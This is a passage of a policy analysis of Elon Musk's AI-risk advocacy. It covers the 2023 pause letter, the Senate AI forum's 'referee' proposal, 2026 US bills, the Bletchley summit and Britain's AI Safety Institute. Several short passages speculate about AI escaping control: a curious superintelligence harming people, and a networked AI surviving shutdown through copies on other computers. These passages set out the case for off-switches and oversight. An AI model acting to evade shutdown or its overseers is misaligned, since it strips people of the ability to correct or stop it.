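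Resentment of OpenAI was a third possible motive. Musk told CNBC that OpenAI's change from a nonprofit was like funding a group to save the Amazon rainforest and watching it become a lumber company. He called himself "a huge idiot" for not securing control in return for his money. He could have feared AI, wanted to sell it and resented the company leading the field at the same time.

Musk had been giving the same warning since 2014, more than eight years before he founded xAI, so he clearly did not invent the worry to help the company. His long record is less useful for explaining why he signed this particular letter, since either sincere fear or commercial advantage could have led him to sign it in March 2023.

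Even if Musk signed purely to hurt OpenAI, it would not follow that people should have ignored the call, because the merit of a pause depended on the risks of AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and Russell signed as university professors. Three DeepMind researchers signed although the pause would have bound their own employer. Some signatories did have business interests, such as Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generator company Stability AI.

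Musk's motive matters more when an argument depends on his word, as when he told the governors in 2017 that he had seen the most advanced AI. The letter's argument did not depend on his word, because anyone could check whether companies were racing and whether they understood their own models.

### Why Musk said he joined the race

Musk explained at xAI's July launch that he would "press pause" on digital superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way." Altman had used nearly the same reasoning when he proposed OpenAI to Musk in 2015.

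Musk registered xAI before the pause letter came out, which makes sense if he never expected a pause. But every laboratory can use the expectation that no pause will happen as a reason to compete, and each new laboratory makes the race harder to stop. OpenAI's founders meant to make AI safer, but by 2023 Musk considered OpenAI part of the problem.

His justification therefore depends on xAI being safer than its rivals. Musk wanted its AI to be "maximally curious," and argued that it would then favour humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not humanity." He preferred this to programming in a moral code, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use and someone might later reverse it. But biologists find mice interesting and still harm them in experiments. A curious machine might keep some people alive to study them, regardless of their welfare. It might also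 find other things more interesting. Musk offered no experiment or proof to rule out these outcomes.

### What other signatories thought

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two computer science students at MIT, asked people why they had signed the pause letter. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that they wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through conversations and the rest in writing. Respondents included computer scientists, law professors and company heads on five continents.

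Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. A large majority of them also did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi, whom FLI lists as a prominent signatory, "disagreed with almost every line."

These signatories mainly wanted to get attention from developers, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, as regulation is meant to do in a competitive industry. Others hoped it would make governments act sooner. They themselves worried mostly about more immediate problems: false information, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. None of them thought AI could be left entirely to the free market, but they disagreed widely about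 how strict the rules should be. Perilli wanted officials to be able to examine training data without stopping OpenAI's work, while James Koppel, a software researcher, opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4.

Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec wrote to replied, and those with doubts about the letter may have been more eager to explain themselves. The students also report more than 50,000 signatures, nearly twice FLI's own count for early May, perhaps because their total includes names FLI had not yet checked. Still, the interviews make Musk's remark about futility more believable, since many people with nothing to gain from delaying OpenAI had signed with the same expectation. They also show that the number of signatures is a poor measure of expert opinion on extinction.

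### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Mitchell had a more serious complaint than the vague limit, telling Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." FLI had cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models that she wrote with Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and another colleague. Gebru and Bender also criticized the letter. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, similarly urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

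The objection applies less to the letter than to Musk's speeches. The letter's signatories asked about propaganda and lost jobs before they asked about losing control of civilization, and the watermarks and liability they proposed would help with harms that already exist. The six-month pause would not have helped much with those harms, because biased or dishonest systems already on the market could have stayed there.

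In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether one fear crowds out another. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated outcomes by how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were, or how much they would matter.

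The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this drop just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

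Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that frightened readers stop caring about bias and fraud. But Mitchell objected to a set of priorities, and bias and fraud can still lose senators' time and research funding even if readers keep caring about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the results, which don't settle the effects on funding and regulatory attention.

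Another version of the objection is that talk of doom advertises AI and draws in investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction. It also concedes that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could well draw attention away from present harms. Musk's July 2023 proposal for an industry body came close to self-regulation, although he still wanted government oversight to follow.

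### The talks with Chinese officials

Musk had never properly answered the objection that a pause binding only American companies might let Chinese ones overtake them. He visited China from May 30 to June 1, 2023. On June 5, in a Twitter discussion with the presidential candidate Robert F. Kennedy Jr., he said he had had "very productive discussions" with China's leaders about the risks of AI and the need for oversight. He said he had warned officials that an overwhelmingly powerful superintelligence built in China would threaten "the sovereignty of the Chinese government," according to Voice of America's *Musk Says China Detailed Plans to Regulate AI* (2023).

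The argument was well chosen because it appealed to a ruling party's interest in protecting its own power. It could therefore persuade officials who care little for a foreign businessman's warnings about humanity. Musk had similarly told Hassabis in 2015 that regulation would speed up AI.

Musk met the foreign minister, Qin Gang, and the ministers responsible for commerce and for industry and technology, according to official statements. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk's quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) reconstructed the visit from government statements and social media. At the time, Reuters had also reported a meeting with Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, but neither Musk nor the government had made it public. The reconstruction includes Musk's opposition to separating American and Chinese supply chains and his thanks for help in keeping Tesla's Shanghai factory open during a lockdown,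 but no conversation about AI. Officials may have left the subject out, as governments often do, but Musk's word is the only evidence of what he said about it.

The Chinese government published draft rules for generative AI in April, seven weeks before Musk arrived, so he did not start Chinese regulation. He nevertheless told Kennedy he understood that China "will be initiating" it. The draft required companies to pass a security assessment before releasing a product and to make sure that its output reflected "core socialist values." The final rules, which took effect that August, dealt mainly with content and data and did not address the risk of AI escaping its makers' control.

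On July 12 Musk told two members of Congress that China was "definitely interested in working in a cooperative international framework for AI regulation," as Singh and Tong reported. Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, doubted this. He thought that even if China's leaders believed the warning, they would not slow down enough, and that Xi Jinping would use AI to cement "totalitarian control." The Washington Times (2023) quoted him placing China on "team genocidal communism," not "team humanity."

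Gallagher's doubt was reasonable, but it did not rule out an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while each thought the other's government was wicked, because both wanted to survive and each could check on the other. A similar agreement would have required China to accept inspection of its data centres, and Musk did not report that anyone had offered this. Musk also had a conflict of interest, which he partly acknowledged when he mentioned "some vested interest in China." The year before, Tesla's Shanghai factory had built more than half of the cars the company sold worldwide.

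### What the call achieved

No leading laboratory paused, and no government ordered a moratorium. Within a year Google and Anthropic had released models that matched or beat GPT-4 on many tests, and xAI was training its own models.

The letter did better at getting attention, which was what most of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees had wanted. Vardi described it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the letter, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October President Joe Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, a weak version of the tracking proposed in the letter, though Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The letter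 may have helped with both, but ChatGPT was so widely used by then that politicians and executives had enough reason to discuss AI without the letter.

The 2023 demand for a pause came mostly from people outside the laboratories it would have restrained. In September 2026 the leaders of those laboratories called for a slowdown themselves, with Musk's backing. Musk's own situation had also changed, because the 2023 pause would have left xAI free to train its first model, while a general slowdown in 2026 would restrict xAI when it was already competing at the frontier.

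## The 2023 Senate forum and the call for a referee

On September 13, 2023, Musk warned a closed meeting of US senators that AI could endanger civilization, then told reporters outside that the industry needed a referee. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had convened the meeting with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. It was the first in a planned series of "AI Insight Forums." Musk had been asking government to learn more about AI since 2017.

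### The meeting

Any senator could attend, according to *Young, Colleagues Host First "AI Insight Forum" with Tech Leaders* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2023). More than 60 did, according to *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (Axios, 2023). The more than 20 guests included Altman, Zuckerberg, Gates, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the national commission on AI. Civil rights and labour groups also took part.

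Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, reported that each guest had three minutes to speak on any topic, after which Schumer and Rounds led a discussion. Three minutes is enough time to give a warning but not to explain how an agency should be designed. The opening statements would have filled about a third of the morning session, which lasted three hours according to SpaceWar.

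Schumer kept the press and the public out of the forum. Confino (2023) reported in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* that he did this because he thought senators needed to hear from experts in a highly technical field. Schumer compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that put public money into American chip factories.

### What Musk said inside and outside

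Musk's words in the room are known only from people who were there. The fullest account, *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023), relies on one unnamed person. Speaking off the cuff, Musk reportedly told senators not to worry about self-driving cars and to concentrate on "deeper AI." He was particularly concerned about data centres large enough to be seen from space, with intelligence that is hard to comprehend today. He also said he had raised the dangers of superintelligence with senior officials in China.

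Musk's "deeper AI" more likely meant digital superintelligence than deep learning, since he had told the governors in 2017 about "a deep intelligence in the network." Edgerton took the phrase to mean deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, but Tesla's driving software uses deep learning too, so on that reading the contrast with self-driving cars would make no sense. Musk had made the same distinction between cars and general AI when he answered Pinker. The distinction also suited Tesla, because NHTSA was investigating Autopilot at the time.

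The remark about data centres was the most useful to lawmakers because inspectors can find buildings that size. Jalonick and O'Brien, who also spoke to attendees, reported that Musk and Schmidt both raised existential risks. Musk did not ask the senators for a particular law or agency in either account.

Musk told reporters, "There is some chance above zero that AI will kill us all," but added that he thought the chance was low, according to FOX Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a 'referee'* (2023). SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could 'kill us all'* (2023) reported that he worried anyway because of "the fragility of human civilization."

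A small chance of losing everything can justify a burdensome precaution, but how burdensome depends on the size of the chance. Musk gave no number. He said the chance was "above zero," which almost nobody can deny. That was also much milder than his comparison of AI to a demon that always defeats the person who summons it.

### What a referee needs

Musk's main conclusion from the forum was that "it's important for us to have a referee," as sports do, to make sure players obey the rules and play fairly. He had used the same comparison with Rogan in 2021. A football referee has agreed rules to enforce, is close enough to see the play, and can penalize players or send them off. By contrast, in September 2023 Congress had written no safety rules for advanced AI, officials had no general right to inspect laboratories, and no agency could fine a company or stop its work solely because a model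 was dangerous.

An AI regulator would need at least rules and access to companies before it could act fairly. Companies would need the rules to know what to avoid, and a regulator without access would learn of a violation only if the company confessed or something went wrong in public. Musk put access first, which is reasonable for a field that few officials understood. But someone would still have to write the rules. In sports, a governing body writes them and the referee applies them, whereas Musk wanted one agency to do both.

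The referee comparison explains why a company might welcome oversight. A team that plays fairly loses to one that cheats unless somebody punishes cheating, and competing AI companies have the same problem. Schumer made a similar point after the forum, according to Akin's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). He said that some companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House, but "rogue companies" would "seek the lowest common denominator."

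The referee comparison fits the danger Musk feared much less well. A referee blows the whistle after a foul, and the match goes on, but Musk had told the governors that acting after the harm would be too late. Scrutineers in motor racing are a closer equivalent, because they inspect each car before the race and can keep it off the track. For AI, that would mean licensing, which is how the FAA regulates aircraft.

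### The federal department and the order of steps

*Elon Musk calls for federal department of AI after Capitol Hill summit* (2023), Newsio's repost of a CNBC report, described Musk's remarks as a call for a new department. His words in FOX Business are closer to a forecast, since he said a regulatory agency "that stands on its own, similar to the FAA or FCC," was likely "at some point."

The difference between a department and an independent agency matters for anyone who wants an impartial referee. A federal department has a secretary whom the president appoints and can dismiss. Congress set up the Federal Communications Commission as a separate body with five members, of whom no more than three may belong to one party. The Federal Aviation Administration, however, has been part of the Department of Transportation since 1967. Musk seems to have cared more about having an agency than about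 who would control it.

Only Congress can create a department, and it rarely does. The newest is the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress established in 2002, 14 months after the September 11 attacks. This supports Musk's view that governments act after disasters, though Congress acted faster than he usually claimed governments do.

Musk told reporters that Congress was "not yet" ready to be the referee. He did not expect officials to start by "jumping in at the deep end and making rules." In his description, the process has five steps:

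1. A group forms to gain insight into AI.
2. Somebody proposes rules.
3. Objections come in "from industry or whatever."
4. The parties reach "sort of a consensus."
5. The rules become law or regulation.

This sequence again puts insight before oversight and gives more detail about the middle steps. Steps two and three resemble the way American agencies normally make rules, in which an agency publishes a draft, anyone may comment, and the agency must consider the comments before it issues the final version. But an agency can do this only if Congress has already passed a law giving it the power, so one law has to come near the beginning, not at the end.

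The agency also doesn't need a consensus. If it did, any large company could block a rule by refusing to agree, and the companies with the most dangerous systems would have the strongest reason to refuse. Musk had told Swisher in 2018 that the rules should come after consultation with industry. Waiting for consensus gives industry much more power than consultation would, and by 2023 Musk had his own AI company. He may only have been predicting how Washington would behave, since he also said he did not know "on what timeframe" anything would happen.

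Still, he had moved back towards government since July, when he had thought an industry body like Hollywood's trade group would be useful.

### How far the agreement went

During the forum, Schumer asked everyone whether government should have a role in overseeing AI. "Every single person raised their hands," he said afterwards. Musk remembered Schumer asking whether they favoured regulation, and thought "almost everyone" had raised a hand.

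Under either version, the raised hands show little about which policies the guests supported. Someone who wanted a government study could raise a hand, as could someone who wanted a ban or an executive who expected the government's role to be mostly subsidies. The guests disagreed once the discussion reached particular rules.

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licences that some other companies favoured. IBM had an interest in the outcome, since it sells AI to businesses and would have been subject to any licensing system. But licences also carry a risk of regulatory capture, and Altman, who had asked Congress for a licensing agency that May, ran the company with the most to lose to new competitors.

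Zuckerberg defended open models, whose files anyone can download and alter. He told reporters that they help "level the playing field." His company, Meta, had released Llama 2 this way in July. Open models are hard for a regulator to oversee because thousands of people, most of them unknown, may be using them after release. Zuckerberg's point about competition also addresses the fear of regulatory capture, since start-ups can build on an open model without a large company's permission.

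Whether to create a new agency also remained undecided. Schumer called it "one of the biggest questions we have to answer." Young wanted to make sure lawmakers did not overregulate, and said it was important to include Republicans because people should be sceptical of government.

Confino observed that the executives' recommendations largely followed their companies' interests, as Musk's did when he told senators not to worry about self-driving cars. His proposal for a referee fit this pattern less well because the referee would also have overseen xAI, although xAI had not yet released a model and there was little for a referee to examine.

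### Criticism of the closed doors

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, refused to attend the forum, which he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech." He asked why Congress would invite "all the biggest monopolists in the world" to give it tips on helping them make more money, and then shut out the public. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the press could not come in and that senators asked no questions.

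Hawley, the senator who most disliked the guest list, also wanted to regulate AI. The day before the forum, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed a new federal authority that could audit certain AI systems for harm before granting them a licence. Their proposal was very close to the FAA-style agency Musk had described to Rogan, and more specific than anything Musk said on the day of the forum.

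Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, estimated the attendees' combined wealth at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the public. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher on algorithmic bias and the only academic invited, saw "a lot of care" taken to make the conversation as balanced as it could be. She said she had tried to draw attention to harms that were already happening.

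The organizers also answered that the forums would keep Senate committees "in the driver's seat" on legislation, according to Young's office, and that senators of both parties could come. These are fair points, because a forum that cannot write law cannot let a company write it. Schumer's comparison with the CHIPS Act was weaker. That law gave money to industry, and companies have no reason to mislead senators about whether they want a subsidy, but they have good reason to mislead them about the cost of a safety rule. Public testimony lets rivals and critics correct such claims.

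### From the forums to the roadmap

Schumer held nine closed forums in all. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) note in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the Senate never released a comprehensive public record of the forums. They run a policy group that asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the meetings.

In May 2024 the four conveners published a roadmap for AI policy. Funding was the easiest subject for the forum's participants to agree on, and the roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year of federal spending on AI outside defence, a figure that came from Schmidt's commission. The roadmap left most questions of regulation to the committees and did not propose Musk's department. Hickok and Rotenberg complain that it contained little about guardrails and mentioned data centres only once.

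Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and personal data then stalled, despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg argue that secrecy contributed, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why they were urgent. Secrecy may have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because Congress also failed to pass privacy standards for social media after holding many public hearings on it.

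### The bills of 2026

By December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), three years after they first proposed a licensing authority.

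The White House filled part of the gap with an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models before release. In June 2026 the administration also used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing" that is voluntary "in name only." Five Democratic senators complained of opaque standards in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). If they are right, the government can remove models from public access before anyone has agreed on the rules.

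Pressure on Congress grew during the autumn. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies sent a letter asking the Senate to let government, "not AI companies," set binding standards (ARI, 2026). John Hickenlooper, who had questioned Musk in Providence as governor of Colorado, was by then a senator. In a letter published in November, he told Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He proposed a select committee on AI and asked for a strong system of third-party evaluation.

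*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals that were pending in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
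| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Condition for release | Meeting government safety standards | Government approval | No binding federal standards |
| Can government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Musk's referee. It would give the government rules to apply, place government evaluators where they can watch the work, and provide penalties. Its sponsors describe it in similar terms. "No industry gets to police itself," Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy, a Republican, spoke of "an outside set of eyes." The MONITOR Act is nearer to the FAA, Musk's other favourite comparison, because nobody could release an advanced model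 without approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, the referee would have no binding federal safety rules to enforce.

None of the three would create the stand-alone agency Musk predicted. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would have the power to block a release. The president can fire the secretary at will, and the Commerce Department also promotes American business. Musk now prefers that rival laboratories review each other's models first, which would give the referee's role to the companies being reviewed.

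The SAFE AI Act also addresses what to do if something goes wrong while officials are still learning, a problem that Musk's order of steps never solved. The Commerce Secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months. In July 2023, Musk predicted digital superintelligence within five or six years. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until July 2028, when five of those years would have passed.

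## The UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023

Seven weeks after the Senate forum, Musk attended the first international summit on AI safety, which the British government held on November 1 and 2, 2023. About 150 politicians, executives, academics and campaigners met at Bletchley Park, a codebreaking center during the Second World War. On the first day, Musk told reporters that AI companies needed a "third-party referee." On the evening of the second day, after the summit had closed, he talked with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in front of an audience at Lancaster House in London.

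Musk's conversation with Sunak took place in London, although The Spectator Australia's *Elon and Rishi’s unseemly love-in* (2023) placed it at Bletchley Park. Musk described the referee's job in his remarks to reporters, but he said only in London that the referee might need little power.

### The remarks to reporters

Dunya News' *Elon Musk says AI Safety Summit aims to establish 'third-party referee'* carried the Reuters account of the summit's first day. Musk said the aim was a "framework for insight," so that an independent referee could watch the leading AI companies and "at least sound the alarm" if it had concerns. He admitted he did not know what the fair rules were, but said "you've got to start with insight before you do oversight."

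Musk said "we" when he spoke of the referee, as if he were one of the hosts, and Reuters reported the referee as the summit's aim. The referee was Musk's interpretation of what the governments were doing. The word "referee" does not appear in the declaration they published that day or in their statement on testing the next day.

Musk also discussed the worry that governments would act before they understood AI. *Elon Musk calls for the AI summit to establish 'third-party referee'* (Villegas, 2023) reported this as Musk's own concern. In the longer Reuters quotation, Musk attributed it to "people in the AI field," who feared that government would "jump the gun on rules," and then said, "I think that's unlikely to happen." He was right about Britain, where Sunak had said a week earlier that the country's answer was "not to rush to regulate."

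Villegas quoted a gloomier remark from the same day. Musk said it was not clear that people could control something far more intelligent than themselves, though "we can aspire to guide it." If control is that uncertain, a referee's warning would help only if somebody then stopped development.

### What Musk told Sunak

Skeptic magazine published an abridged transcript of the London conversation. Sunak asked what governments should do about the risks of AI. Musk answered that government should play a role when public safety is at risk. He said digital superintelligence meets that standard but most software does not, because an app crashing on a phone is not a catastrophe.

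Musk said people in Silicon Valley who had never dealt with a regulator feared that rules would crush innovation, slow them down and be annoying. He agreed that "it will be annoying", but still thought a referee was a good thing, as in sport. He said he knew regulators all over the world through his rocket, car and satellite businesses and disagreed with less than 1% of their regulations.

Musk's support for regulation was more believable because he admitted that regulation has drawbacks. The percentage is less helpful because it gives every rule equal weight. A rocket company could accept a thousand minor rules and still fight the one that delays its launches.

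Sunak asked whether governments could build expertise fast enough. Musk doubted it. He said AI's capability was growing at least fivefold a year, without saying how he measured this, and that government "isn't used to moving at that speed." But he thought that even without firm regulations or any means of enforcement, "simply having insight" and being able to tell the public about concerns would be "very powerful."

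"Well, hopefully we can do better than that," Sunak replied.

On this point Sunak wanted more than Musk was asking for, even though Musk had warned about AI for nine years and Sunak had just promised not to rush into regulation.

### The off-switch for robots

The most concrete safety measure Musk suggested was for humanoid robots, which he said could "basically chase you anywhere." Euronews' *Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak discuss 'disruptive force' of AI* (2023) quoted his proposal for a "hardwired local cut-off that you can't update from the Internet." For example, someone might say a keyword to put the robot into a safe state. He reasoned that an attacker can override anything a software update can change. Musk and Sunak agreed that such switches might be needed, according to the South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak chat China, killer robots* (2023).

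The New European made fun of this, observing that it was hard to disagree that killer robots should have off-switches. But an obvious rule can still be worth having. Factory machines have had emergency stop buttons for decades. Musk's version would have applied to Tesla, which was developing a humanoid robot. It is also an answer to the question Brooks asked in 2017 about what behaviour Musk wanted to change. A robot that used its ordinary software to detect the keyword could lose that ability in a bad update, so a separate circuit would have to detect it.

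A local switch works on a robot because the robot is in one place. It would not work against the "deep intelligence in the network" that Musk had told the governors was the hardest danger to grasp. Such a system could run on thousands of computers, and if someone switched one computer off, copies could survive on the others.

### How much a warning can do

The referee Musk proposed in 2023 was much weaker than the regulator he had described in 2017, which would have made every company pause until the regulator was satisfied. At Bletchley Park he did not say the referee could forbid, fine or delay anything. He said "at least" when he spoke of sounding the alarm, so he may have meant this as a minimum that governments would add to later. In London, however, he called sounding the alarm "very powerful" by itself.

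Some bodies do achieve a lot through warnings. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes. It cannot order an airline to make them, but recipients adopt roughly four in five of its recommendations. The board can legally compel people to hand over evidence, and the FAA can turn the board's recommendations into binding orders. Musk did not mention either advantage for his referee.

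A body that can only warn has some advantages. A government can set it up quickly, without waiting for a legislature. Companies may share more with it because it cannot punish them for what it finds. They also have less reason to try to capture it than a licensing agency, since it cannot keep their rivals off the market.

But warnings alone do not stop the competitive race, which Musk had used to justify regulation. A company that responds to a warning loses ground to one that ignores it, so both have a reason to carry on. A power to delay every company would remove that reason. Warnings work only indirectly, by frightening customers or persuading legislators to create that power, and Musk thought there might not be enough time for this.

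Observing AI models is also difficult. When Sunak asked about open models, Musk said he had a "slight bias" towards them because outsiders can at least see what is going on. He then questioned that reason, saying that a model is "a gigantic file of inscrutable numbers." Nobody can read it and predict what it will do, the way a programmer can with ordinary code, so people have to run it and test it. A referee would therefore need skilled staff, powerful computers and enough time with each model before its release, as well as permission to inspect it.

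### Why China had to attend

Sunak had invited China to the summit. The former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to him that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation because the Chinese state used AI to curtail freedom (Henshall, 2023, *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*). On stage, Sunak asked Musk whether Britain should engage with China and whether it could trust the Chinese.

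Musk did not answer the question about trust, but he called China's presence "essential." He said the biggest objection he heard to any AI regulation was that China would not follow it and would "jump into the lead." He answered that China was willing to take part in AI safety, citing talks he said he had held with its leaders that year, and he thanked China for coming. "Really, if they are not participants, it's pointless," he said.

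Attending a conference is weak evidence that a country will accept limits. Sunak pointed out that China had signed the same communiqué as everyone else, but it left each country free to choose its own policies. The next day, China was not among the countries that endorsed government testing of new models. The hosts may simply have limited that session to closer partners, since the participants spoke of cooperation between governments "with aligned interests."

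Musk's word "pointless" was also too strong, since a referee could be useful without China. He told Sunak in the same conversation that the San Francisco and London areas were the two leading centres of AI development. If he was right, a referee that watched only American and British companies would still see the most advanced systems first. His referee would not have slowed those companies down, so they could have accepted it without falling behind China. China's participation is essential only for stronger measures, such as a pause.

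### How critics judged the conversation

The New Statesman writer who attended Sunak's conversation with Musk called it a "fawning, softball interview" conducted entirely on Musk's terms. The press sat in the back rows and could not ask questions. The Spectator Australia asked why a prime minister was inviting a foreign billionaire to "pre-empt parliament" by shaping Britain's regulations. Other commentators objected to Sunak's choice of guest because, as Henshall reported, many people thought Musk had promoted misinformation and hate speech as the owner of X.

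Hours before his conversation with Sunak, Musk posted a cartoon mocking the political leaders who claimed at the summit to take the risks of AI seriously. On stage, however, he thanked Sunak and said the event would "go down in history as being very important."

The complaint about deference is largely fair. Sunak asked some useful questions about government, and his reply about doing "better than that" was a real disagreement. But in the transcript he never asks about xAI, which had joined an agreement on safety testing that day and would announce its first Grok model within days. He could have asked whether Musk would let a referee delay Grok, and the answer would have revealed more about Musk's commitment to oversight than his general support for referees did.

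Critics had a weaker basis for saying that the conversation drew attention away from the summit. It produced competing headlines, and Henshall's was about Musk's prediction that AI would make all jobs optional rather than about testing. But Musk's fame may also have brought the subject to people who would never read a diplomatic declaration. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

### What the summit produced

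Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published on the first day of the summit. The declaration states that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional," and names problems of control as one source of that harm. The signatories agreed to study the risks together and develop their own policies in response, but the declaration did not create an inspector or impose obligations on companies.

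The next day, ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies endorsed a plan for governments to test new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Bracknell News reported that the agreement was voluntary and that Sunak thought "binding requirements" would probably be necessary later. The countries at the summit also backed a scientific report on AI risks and capabilities, led by Bengio, who had signed the pause letter.

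Sunak's third result was the AI Safety Institute, a British government body to carry out such tests.

Some participants wanted to go further. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists ideas that they put off to later summits in South Korea and France. These included turning the voluntary commitments into law and, in some circumstances, making developers prove a model safe before release by passing it through "gates." Participants also suggested testing models during training and requiring an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. In proposing gates, they came much closer to Musk's 2017 request for a regulator than he did himself in November 2023, when he asked only for a referee.

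The title of Meyer (2023), *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start*, is a fair verdict. The declaration changed no company's obligations, but in it the United States and China publicly agreed that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. The testing plan was more useful because it gave officials a way to assess that risk themselves.

Little of this can be credited to Musk. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) announced the institute on October 26, six days before Musk called for a referee. He justified it without mentioning Musk, arguing that companies should not be "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess threats to national security. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and took over its safety research, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The government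 had already put £100 million into the taskforce.

Sunak's argument sounds like Musk's insight before oversight. In the October speech he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for a technology that people did not yet fully understand. But Ducey had made the same point against Musk in 2017, and cautious governments have long reasoned this way. Musk's years of warnings may have helped make the subject respectable. His only definite contribution was that his company joined the testing agreement, though it had not yet released a model to test.

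### The institute as a working referee

Britain's AI Safety Institute has operated for three years in nearly the way Musk described, which makes it the best available test of his idea. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute was "not a regulator," would not declare any system safe and would have no responsibility for release decisions. Ministers hoped its tests would serve as "an early warning system." Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, and it is now part of the Cabinet Office.

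| Power | Regulator Musk described in 2017 | Referee Musk described in 2023 | UK institute in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe companies' work | Yes | Yes, by unstated means | Only if companies agree |
| Warn the public | Implied | Yes | Yes |
| Write binding rules | Yes, after learning about AI | None stated | No |
| Make companies wait | Yes | None stated | No |

The AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and it tests some models before their public release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute "highly effective" and credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and attracting technical experts despite paying less than industry. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

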